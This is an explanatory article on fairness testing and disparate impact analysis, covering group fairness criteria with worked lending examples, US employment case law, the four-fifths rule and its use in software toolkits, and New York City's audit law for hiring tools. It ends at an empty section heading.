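# Fairness testing and disparate impact analysis in AI systems

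## What a fairness test compares

Fairness testing measures whether a decision system treats people differently by group, such as race, sex or age. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, which learn from past records to predict something about a person, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or a defendant will commit another crime. Employers, lenders, courts and welfare offices then act on the predictions. A tester takes a batch of these decisions, splits it by protected group (people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination) and compares some rate across the groups. Disparate impact analysis, a related legal method, comes from US employment law of the early 1970s and concerns neutral rules that harm one group more than another.

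Most of the disagreement is over which rate to compare. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, often giving the same one several names, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) called the field's terminology "wildly inconsistent". Psychologists who studied school and job tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already worked out close relatives of most of the criteria in use today, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recount in their textbook chapter *Classification*. T. Anne Cleary, for example, examined whether knowing a student's race helped predict college grades once the test score was known.

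### From a score to a decision

A lender's model uses what the lender knows about an applicant, such as income and credit history, to produce a score. A higher score means the applicant is more likely to repay. The lender picks a threshold and accepts everyone who scores above it. Raising the threshold rejects more people who would default, but also more people who would repay.

Hiding the protected trait from a model does little to prevent discrimination, because other variables carry information about the trait and act as proxies for it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One such visit is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a whole browsing history contains many such clues, and a model can combine them into a good guess even if nobody designed it to. Testers therefore examine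 the resulting decisions and what later happened to the people affected.

Every decision about a loan falls into one of four cells.

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | True positive | False positive |
| Refused | False negative | True negative |

The tester fills in this table once for each group. The base rate is the share of the group that would repay, whatever the lender decides. The selection rate is the share of the group that the lender accepts. The true positive rate is the acceptance rate among people who would repay, and the false positive rate is the acceptance rate among people who would default. The positive predictive value is the share of accepted people who repay.

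The word "positive" often causes confusion because its meaning depends on the application. In lending and hiring, it usually means the outcome people want, so a false positive benefits the applicant. In a score that predicts crime or fraud, it means the bad outcome, so a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion.

### The group criteria

In the formulas below, $G$ is a person's group, $Y$ is the true outcome (1 for someone who would repay), $\hat{Y}$ is the decision (1 for acceptance) and $R$ is the score. The letters $a$ and $b$ stand for any two groups.

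A system meets demographic parity when the selection rate is the same in every group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)$$

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. It is 1 under exact parity, and US regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough warning line. A major practical advantage of this comparison is that the tester needs only a list of decisions and each person's group, not outcomes. The moral argument for it is that all groups have an equal claim to whatever is on offer.

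*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) contains the best-known critique of demographic parity. Its first objection is that a company can meet demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. This can happen without ill intent, since the company may have less data on one group. The people it picked carelessly will then do worse on average, which gives their group a bad record. The second objection is that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay a loan, a lender that accepted exactly those people would have an impact ratio of 0.67.

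Hardt and his co-authors proposed to compare people who have the same true outcome. Their weaker criterion, equal opportunity, covers only those who would repay, and holds when the true positive rate is the same in every group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=b)$$

Equalized odds adds the same condition for those who would default, so that false positive rates match as well:

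$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=b) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

A perfect predictor always passes, but the best predictor that anyone could build from the data may still fail if it is imperfect, because it generally has different error rates in groups with different base rates. Equalizing those rates can require the lender to make worse predictions for some group than it could otherwise make. Barocas and colleagues answer that unequal error rates still show who is harmed by the mistakes, and that publishing them gives the lender a reason to collect better data on the group it predicts badly. They concede the harder objection that both criteria use the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, as a measure of what people deserve. Equal error rates do not help when the label itself reflects past injustice.

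Predictive parity reverses the conditioning. It holds when the positive predictive value is the same in every group, so that an acceptance means the same thing whoever receives it:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=b)$$

A stricter version, which the textbook calls sufficiency, also requires the people refused to have the same repayment rate across groups.

Calibration within groups applies the idea to the score itself. Of the people in any group who score 30%, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other value:

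$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, G=a) = r \quad \text{for every score } r \text{ and every group } a$$

Calibration is a property of groups and gives no guarantee about any one person. Decisions based on a score that is perfectly calibrated in every group can also easily fail predictive parity. Suppose a calibrated score for loan repayment takes only the values 80%, 60% and 20%. In one group of 100 people, 40 have the top score, 40 the middle one and 20 the lowest; in another group of 100, the numbers are 10, 35 and 55. A lender who accepts everyone above 50% accepts 80 people in the first group, of whom 56 repay, and 45 in the second, of whom 29 repay. The positive predictive values are therefore 70% and 64%. By contrast, if a score satisfies equalized odds, so do the decisions at any single threshold.

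Models are often roughly calibrated within groups even when developers don't aim for it. Barocas and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard type of model, to predict income from US census survey data for California, Texas and Florida, with no fairness constraint. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Theory predicts this whenever a model can infer group membership from the data. Calibration within groups therefore doesn't show that a developer did anything beyond ordinary training.

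### One set of applicants, three rules

In this example, groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants. In group A 60 would repay, compared with 40 in group B, and the rest would default. A lender considers three decision rules, and the table gives every measure for each rule.

| | Rule 1, group A | Rule 1, group B | Rule 2, group A | Rule 2, group B | Rule 3, group A | Rule 3, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
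| Repayers accepted | 45 | 30 | 42 | 32 | 45 | 24 |
| Defaulters accepted | 10 | 15 | 8 | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Base rate | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 55% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 32% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | 70% | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% | 20% | 30% | 37.5% | 13.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 81.8% | 66.7% | 84% | 64% | 75% | 75% |
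| Impact ratio (B to A) | | 0.82 | | 1.00 | | 0.53 |

Rule 1 satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity, because in both groups a repayer has a 75% chance of getting a loan and a defaulter has a 25% chance. But group A contains more repayers, so the lender accepts 55 applicants from group A and 45 from group B, which violates demographic parity. The rule also violates predictive parity, because a third of the accepted applicants in group B default, compared with fewer than a fifth in group A.

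Under Rule 2 the lender accepts half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. This disadvantages repayers in group A, 70% of whom get a loan, compared with 80% of repayers in group B. The two groups' repayment rates among accepted applicants also differ even more than under Rule 1. A tester who looked only at overall accuracy would miss these differences, because Rule 2 gives the right answer for 74 people in each group.

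Rule 3 meets predictive parity because three quarters of the accepted applicants in each group repay. A loan officer who sees only the accepted files would see no problem. But the lender refuses 40% of the applicants who would repay in group B and 25% of those in group A, and the impact ratio is 0.53. The rule also fails the stricter test of sufficiency, because 37.5% of the people refused in group A would have repaid, compared with 23.5% in group B.

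Mathematicians have proved that when base rates differ between groups, no usable rule can satisfy all the criteria, whatever other numbers are chosen.

In practice, a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so estimating true and false positive rates requires assumptions or data from elsewhere. Samples are also small. With 100 people per group, a gap at least as large as 55% to 45% would arise by chance about one time in six even if the lender's rule accepted both groups at the same underlying rate. For this reason, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) argues against the usual practice of comparing a single number with a fixed cut-off, which raises false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. AIF360, an open-source toolkit for fairness tests, makes this practice easy with ready-made functions that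 return the gap between groups for each criterion. For equalized odds, the function returns the larger of the gaps in the two error rates.

The same conflicts appear in actual credit data. Barocas and colleagues took Federal Reserve statistics from 2003 on the credit scores of 174,047 people and their later payment records, and assumed that a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns. When they set thresholds to maximise profit, the true positive rate for Asian borrowers was twice that for Black borrowers. When they made acceptance rates equal, the false positive rate, which is the share of people who would fall behind on payments but still get loans, was more than three times as high for Black borrowers as for Asian borrowers. In an earlier analysis of the same data, a single threshold for everyone earned more than equalized odds, and equalized odds earned more than demographic parity.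 Barocas and colleagues note that they could change the thresholds but could not retrain the score, so each criterion may cost lenders less than their results suggest.

### What group rates cannot show

All these criteria use only the group, the outcome and the score or decision. Hardt and colleagues proved that this limits what they can detect by constructing two situations that no such test can distinguish. In one, an applicant's financial conduct predicts repayment, and the best predictor is more accurate because it also uses race or a stand-in for it, such as the language spoken at home. Most people would call that profiling. In the other, repayment depends on wealth alone, wealth differs between the races, and the best predictor uses only wealth. The joint distribution of outcomes, groups and scores is the same in both situations, so any such test must give the same result for both scores.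 To tell them apart, an investigator has to know what the variables mean and what causes what.

Two other families of definitions try to go further than the group criteria. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, holds when similar people receive similar outcomes. In Ferrara's notation, $D(M(x), M(y)) \leq d(x, y)$, where $M$ is the system, $d$ is the distance between two people and $D$ is the distance between their outcomes. Counterfactual fairness, from Kusner and colleagues, holds when a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changed accordingly. Both are hard to test because someone has to decide what makes two applicants similar, or defend a causal account of how race or sex affects a person's life. The group criteria remain more widely used mainly because they avoid these questions.

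### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law separates two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when an employer refuses to interview women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than others and the person responsible cannot justify the practice, even if they did not intend the harm. Only some antidiscrimination statutes allow disparate impact claims. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the disparate impact theory began with Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employment discrimination, and the Supreme Court's 1971 interpretation of it.

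That case was *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company ran a power station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it openly confined its Black employees to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job anywhere else in the plant. That year it dropped the policy and began to require a high-school diploma for transfers out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees outside the Labor Department. Existing staff without a diploma could later qualify for a transfer by passing two tests, of general intelligence and mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

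The requirements applied to everyone, and the lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but their effects differed by race. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two the company used. This evidence is thin by later standards because neither pair of figures describes the people who applied for jobs at Draper, but the gaps were so wide that this hardly mattered.

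A unanimous Court ruled against Duke Power. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless business necessity justifies them. Duke Power had never studied whether diplomas or test scores were related to the work. A vice president testified that the company had required them because it judged that they would improve the quality of its workforce. White employees hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs well and win promotions without a diploma. Burger wrote that employers could still use tests and that nobody had a right to a job because they belonged to a minority, but that a test had to measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

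HR-Guide's *EEO* summary sets out three steps in a modern disparate impact claim under Title VII. The plaintiff first proves, usually with statistics, that a particular practice has a substantial adverse impact on a protected group, and the employer may challenge the figures or present its own. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", a statutory standard quoted in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. That dispute concerned a transit agency's cut-off score for new recruits, so a challenged practice can be a threshold. If the employer meets the standard, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer has declined to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose.

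In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court made the employer's burden at the second step much lighter. The employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, and the plaintiff had to disprove it. Congress reversed this in 1991, when it wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII.

Lending has its own statute, but the loan example shows how the three steps use different columns of a fairness test. Suppose the lender uses Rule 3. A plaintiff starts with selection rates, 60% against 32%. The lender responds with predictive parity, arguing that its score serves its purpose because accepted applicants repay at the same rate in both groups. The plaintiff then presents Rule 1, which yields 100 loans instead of 92, keeps the overall default rate at 25%, and raises the impact ratio from 0.53 to 0.82. If Rule 1 was available to the lender, it would struggle to justify keeping Rule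 3.

Moving from Rule 1 to Rule 2 would close the remaining gap in selection rates. The lender could keep the same model and would only need to raise the threshold for group A and lower it for group B. But it would then hold applicants with the same score to different thresholds because of their group, which is disparate treatment.

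## The four-fifths rule for job selection and its use in software

After *Griggs*, an employer whose test rejected far more Black applicants than white ones had to show that the test was related to the job. But it was unclear how large a gap created that duty, and the federal agencies that enforced the law had issued conflicting guidelines on tests. In 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor agreed on a single set, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under their four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. Software developers later adopted the figure as a general test of whether an algorithm is fair, a use the agencies never intended.

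### Where 0.8 came from and what it triggered

The four-fifths threshold is older than the Guidelines. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced it to guidance that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. They found no official reasoning for it, only a later employment-testing handbook's anecdotal account of the drafters' meeting. In that account, one camp wanted 70%, another 90%, and they compromised on 80%. The drafters also wanted a test of statistical significance, but the consultants who had to enforce the guidance could not realistically have run one. Federal officials also needed something simple, because the EEOC faced an estimated 80,000 investigations a year.

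Employers apply the rule separately to the sexes and to racial and ethnic groups. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), which the other agencies also signed, gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the ratio for American Indians falls below 0.80. The Guidelines do not cover age or disability.

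If a test's ratio fell below 0.8, the employer had to validate the test, that is, prove that it was related to the job. A low ratio alone did not make the test unlawful. The agencies accepted three kinds of proof: statistical evidence that people with higher scores did the job better, evidence that the test consisted of a representative sample of the work, or evidence that it measured a trait, such as honesty, that mattered for the job. The employer also had to look for equally valid alternatives with less adverse impact. It could avoid validation by switching to a procedure that had no adverse impact.

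An employer whose ratios stayed above 0.8 usually did not have to prove anything. Under their "bottom line" approach, the agencies looked first at the whole hiring process and normally left the separate steps alone if the final result showed no adverse impact. Validation studies were expensive and technically demanding, so employers had a strong reason to keep their ratios above 0.8. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC now plans to rescind the Guidelines.

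The agencies described the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb from the start. The EEOC (2024) edition of the Guidelines includes exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not be adverse impact if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual set of applicants.

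Courts have given the rule even less weight. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court remarked that the rule had "not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". Raghavan, a computer scientist, and Kim, a law professor, reviewed the case law in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* and concluded that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Some plaintiffs have established the first step of a claim with such a ratio, while others have failed because their samples were too small. Employers have also lost when arguing that a ratio above 0.8 protects them. In *EEOC v. Schuster Co.* (2021), a federal court held that meeting the rule was not a sufficient defence when other statistical tests showed a significant gap.

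### Effect size and chance

Judges prefer significance tests because the impact ratio does not reflect sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. The first has 100 applicants of each sex and the second has 10. Both have an impact ratio of 0.67, but if the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would have indicated adverse impact on men instead.

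The two-proportion z statistic measures how surprising a gap would be if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection. It divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance alone would typically produce:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants, and $\bar{p}$ is the selection rate for all applicants combined. For the first firm, $\bar{p}$ is 0.25, the denominator is 0.061, and $z$ is 0.10 divided by 0.061, or about 1.6. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

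| Applicants of each sex | Men hired | Women hired | Impact ratio | z | Chance of a gap this large in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 0.67 | 5.2 | less than one in a million |

The last column relies on an approximation that is poor for small samples. Fisher's exact test avoids this by counting the possible outcomes. In the smallest firm, 10 men and 10 women compete for five jobs. There are 15,504 ways to choose five people out of 20, and if sex made no difference, each would be equally likely. Men get at least three of the jobs in 7,752 of them. A result at least this favourable to men would occur half the time by chance, so it is not evidence that the firm favours men.

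The same count shows the weakness of significance tests. Men get at least four of the five jobs in 2,352 of the possible selections, or 15%, so a firm this small could hire four men and one woman, an impact ratio of 0.25, without a significant result. In 1979, the agencies said they did not rely mainly on significance tests because even a large real difference will probably go unconfirmed in a small sample.

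In very large samples, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. If a hiring platform passes 50.5% of 100,000 men and 50% of 100,000 women, $z$ is 2.2 and the gap is significant, although the impact ratio is 0.99. Raghavan and Kim therefore approve of courts that consider both the size of a gap and its significance and apply no fixed formula. Without a fixed formula, experts can reach different conclusions by using different tests. For the firm with 100 applicants of each sex, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 14%, compared with 10% from the z statistic. In a 2016 case against San Francisco that Watkins and Chen cite, one side's expert found no significant disparity using Fisher's test, while the other side's expert found one using the chi-squared test, which for two groups is equivalent to the z test.

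### High pass rates and low ones

The ratio can also mislead when samples are large enough to rule out chance. Suppose 98% of white applicants and 95% of Black applicants pass a background check. The impact ratio is 0.97, well above the 0.8 threshold. But 5% of Black applicants fail compared with 2% of white applicants, so Black applicants are 2.5 times as likely to be rejected because of the check. With 1,000 people in each group, $z$ is about 3.65. In 1979, the agencies discussed a very similar hypothetical, in which an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record and so excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. They said they would treat this as adverse impact despite a ratio of 0.94.

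The four-fifths rule allows selective employers a much smaller gap in hiring rates. In Raghavan and Kim's example, one employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, so it fails with a ratio of 0.75. Another hires 90% and 73%, so it passes with a ratio of 0.81. For every 1,000 Black applicants, the first employer hires five fewer than it would at the white rate, and the second hires 170 fewer. These figures alone don't show which employer is behaving worse, since that depends on the job and the reasons for the gap, but it would be strange to investigate only the first.

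### Who counts as an applicant

An employer can change its selection rates by influencing how many people apply. Suppose a firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.67. If a recruitment drive attracts 100 more women and the firm hires 10 of them, it hires equal numbers of men and women, but its impact ratio falls to 0.5 because it has hired 30 of 200 women. If instead the firm's reputation deters 40 women whom it would have rejected anyway, it hires 20 of 60 women, a higher rate than for men, and appears to have no adverse impact on women. The Guidelines make exceptions for recruitment drives and discouraged applicants, but an investigator has to know that the drive or the discouragement happened to apply them.

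In 1979, the agencies considered an applicant to be someone who had shown an interest in the job, on a form or in conversation. Some hiring software has no applicants in this sense. Raghavan and Kim describe a tool that searches the profiles on a jobs platform and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter. The denominator of the selection rate could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications. Each choice gives a different ratio, and a company that tests its own tool can pick the most favorable one.

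A vendor that tests a model before any employer has used it has to guess who will apply. A model that selects equal shares of each group in New York may not do so in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. A vendor worried about its ratio for women could add well-qualified women to the test data, which would raise the ratio without changing how the model treats anyone. It could also use a small dataset to make a statistically significant disparity less likely. A claim that a model passes the four-fifths rule is therefore incomplete without a description of the test data.

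Many models give scores and leave the decision to the employer. Selection rates then depend on the cut-off score, and a vendor can find a cut-off that equalises the rates even when one group ranks well below the other. If the employer interviews people in order of rank until it fills the job, the four-fifths test at that cut-off is a poor guide to who gets hired.

### From a guideline to a software setting

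The ratio entered computer science largely through *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), by Feldman and colleagues. They defined a dataset as having disparate impact if

$$\frac{P(C=\text{YES} \mid X=0)}{P(C=\text{YES} \mid X=1)} \leq 0.8$$

where $C$ is the decision and $X$ is 1 for the majority group and 0 for everyone else. They also proposed a way to alter the data so that a model trained on it would meet the standard.

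Watkins and Chen compare this definition with the Guidelines and object to several changes. Under the Guidelines, a low ratio is evidence that leads federal agencies to ask an employer for more information. The definition treats a low ratio as disparate impact itself, for any decision and any trait, so it leaves out business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives. It also sorts people into two groups and compares the minority with the majority, while the Guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest rate. This last change can reverse a result. Suppose an employer selects 40% of the majority, 50% of one minority and 36% of another. The last group passes with a ratio of 0.9 when compared with the majority, but fails with a ratio of 0.72 when compared with the group that has the highest rate.

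Feldman and his co-authors had written that they chose the value 0.8 for "notational convenience only", but much of the software that followed left out this caveat. Watkins and Chen examined seven fairness tools in February 2022 and found that six suggested a threshold of 80%. The four open-source tools had more than 600,000 downloads in total. Audit-AI's documentation called 0.8 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures too, such as false positive rates, although the Guidelines offer no support for this. A commercial tool for mortgage lenders used 80% even though the federal fair-lending regulations do not mention the rule. Only Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, and Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who had noticed this, looked up the figure in AIF360 and used that instead.

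Watkins and Chen worry mainly that companies will treat a passing ratio as proof of compliance and never find out why a gap exists. A developer can remove a gap by altering the data, but a legal remedy has to address its cause. They acknowledge that they have no data on how the toolkits have affected anyone and cannot show how far the 2015 paper caused the rule to spread. Their evidence is limited to the documentation given to users, which in several cases was plainly wrong about the law.

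The EEOC addressed the same misunderstanding in *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on hiring software. It called the ratio "merely a rule of thumb" and advised employers to ask vendors whether they had relied on the ratio or on a test of statistical significance. An employer could be liable for a discriminatory tool even if the vendor had wrongly told the employer that the tool was safe.

### Objections to equal selection rates

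A better statistical test would fix the sample-size problem but would still compare selection rates. Some critics object to any such comparison, and their objections apply to every form of demographic parity.

One objection to the rule is that equal selection rates can conceal bad choices. Hardt and colleagues worried about employers that choose carelessly in one group. Dwork and colleagues had already described a deliberate version in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), in which an employer that wants to keep women out interviews the right number of women but picks unqualified ones, then cites their poor results as a reason to hire fewer. The rule compares selection rates, not ability, so even a model that selects people at random passes. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would do a job well, and a firm chooses 20 of the men by careful interviews and 20 of the women by lot. Its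 impact ratio is 1 because it selected both groups at the same rate, but it might get 16 good workers among the men and would expect only eight among the women.

Hardt and colleagues also object that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ. This is a serious problem for anyone who defines fairness as parity or sets a target close to it, as a 2022 settlement over Meta's housing adverts did. It matters much less under the Guidelines. If an employer's perfect test failed the four-fifths rule because the groups' base rates were too far apart, the employer could validate the test and keep it, unless someone found an equally good alternative with a smaller gap. The objection therefore applies most strongly to software that only checks the ratio.

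Equal rates for large groups can also hide gaps in smaller ones. Consider 400 applicants, 100 in each combination of race and sex.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| White applicants | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| Both races | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 120 of 400 |

The selection rate is 30% for each race and 30% for each sex, so every impact ratio in a standard test is 1. Yet Black men are five times as likely to be selected as Black women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns et al., 2018) made this problem widely known. In 1979, the agencies had told employers that they did not have to compare subgroups, because they thought a neutral selection test with no impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one on a combination of the two. By 2023 the EEOC had changed its approach, and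 its guidance gave Asian women as an example of a group on which a tool could have an adverse impact.

Adding a few combinations of traits to the test helps, but testing them all soon becomes impractical. Ten traits with two values each produce 1,024 combinations, most of which will contain too few people for a reliable comparison. Kearns and colleagues proposed searching a large, defined family of subgroups for the worst violation, giving less weight to small subgroups. They proved that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, but practical approximations worked on real data. Comparing error rates can hide gaps between subgroups in the same way that testing for demographic parity can.

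### Why testers still use selection rates

Defenders of parity tests reply that every rival criterion relies on outcome data, which an employer lacks for the people it rejected and which may be biased for the people it hired. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women in a firm's past data did good work, but managers gave good ratings to all 50 of the men and only 30 of the women. Measured against those ratings, a model that reproduces them exactly has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for both sexes, so it satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity. Its impact ratio is 0.6, below the four-fifths threshold, so only the comparison of selection rates flags the model.

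Raghavan and Kim give this as a main reason to keep parity tests. They add that the tests draw attention to inequalities that are taken as given under other measures, and push companies to look for equally accurate models with smaller gaps. But the ratio of 0.6 would be the same if only 30 of the women really had done good work. Selection rates can show that a gap needs an explanation, but someone has to investigate the ratings to find that explanation.

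For audits of software before an employer uses it, Raghavan and Kim propose keeping the comparison of selection rates and adding three measures. The first is predictive validity, or how accurately the model predicts the outcome at the cut-off the employer will use. The second is differential validity, which compares that accuracy across groups and would reveal, for example, a model that predicts well for men but no better than chance for women. The third is subgroup calibration, or whether people with the same score have the same outcomes regardless of group. A developer can calculate all three because its training data include outcomes. If a model predicts who will stay for two years, the developer already knows which past employees stayed.

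These measures depend on the label, so they bring back the problem that parity tests avoid. Raghavan and Kim want firms to document how they define their labels and where the data come from. They also suggest checking whether the best model for one group differs sharply from the best model for another, which can be a sign that similar people received different labels. Methods for doing this with complex models are still immature. Past employees may also differ from future applicants in ways that no audit can foresee. For these reasons, they argue that passing an audit should not protect a company from a later discrimination claim. If it did, companies would have an incentive to choose data that let them pass.

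## New York City's law on auditing hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has calculated the software's impact ratios within the past year and the employer has posted the results on its website. Under the Uniform Guidelines, by contrast, an employer's selection rates usually stay private until an investigator or a plaintiff demands them. Enforcement of the city's law began on 5 July 2023. Wright and colleagues noted in *Null Compliance* (2024) that no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

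### Tools, employers and auditors

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or classify candidates, but only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a résumé score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30% each. It doesn't apply if the employer uses the same software but weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule the other two.

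A tool that just decides whom to interview also needs an audit, but only if the people it assesses have applied for a specific job. DCWP's answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), exclude software that searches résumé banks or invites people to apply, so a tool that recommends profiles to recruiters needs no audit. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to such an office. Employment agencies in the city must also comply. The law places no duties on vendors, even though most employers lease their tools from them.

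A vendor may still commission an audit of its tool and share it with customers. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. Auditors do not need a licence, and DCWP does not keep a list of approved auditors.

The employer must post a summary that includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, their selection rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days in advance, it must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and what characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough to meet this requirement. The notice must explain how to request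 an alternative process if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### Calculating the ratios

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, using the categories employers use to report to the EEOC. The auditor then calculates the impact ratios separately within each of these three sets. These rows come from DCWP's worked example of a tool that screens résumés.

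| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Some of the combined categories are very small. The only ratio below 0.8 in the example is for the 17 Native American women, and it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them. DCWP therefore lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the reason for leaving it out, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate.

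A percentage cutoff is a poor way to exclude small samples. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a category of almost 2,000 people because it falls below the 2% limit, even though that is enough for a reliable comparison. In an audit of 168, the auditor has to include a category of four. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted a fifth of their impact ratios under this rule, mostly for Indigenous groups.

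Some tools give each applicant a score and select nobody. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, $m$, and calculates the share of each category that scores above it. With $R$ for the score and $G$ for the group, the impact ratio of group $a$ is

$$\frac{P(R>m \mid G=a)}{\max_b P(R>m \mid G=b)}$$

In DCWP's second example, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Fifty of the 92 men (54.3%) and 34 of the 76 women (44.7%) score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82. The gaps are much wider in the categories that combine sex with race or ethnicity. Twelve of the 16 Hispanic men score above the median, compared with three of the 12 Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. This audit meets every requirement, and Local Law 144 would let the employer keep using the tool.

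An earlier draft of the rules compared groups' average scores, according to a summary on JD Supra, a website for legal commentary. The ratio of two averages depends on the scale. Group averages of 80 and 90 give a ratio of 0.89, but if the vendor subtracts 70 from every score, the ratio falls to 0.5, even though nobody's rank has changed. Comparing the share of each group that scores above the median avoids this problem but does not match how employers use scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1, and the employer interviews the top 20 people. If 16 of them are men and four are women, the ratio at the real cut-off is 0.25. For this reason, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, recommends measuring gaps across the whole range of scores.

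### What an audit can leave out

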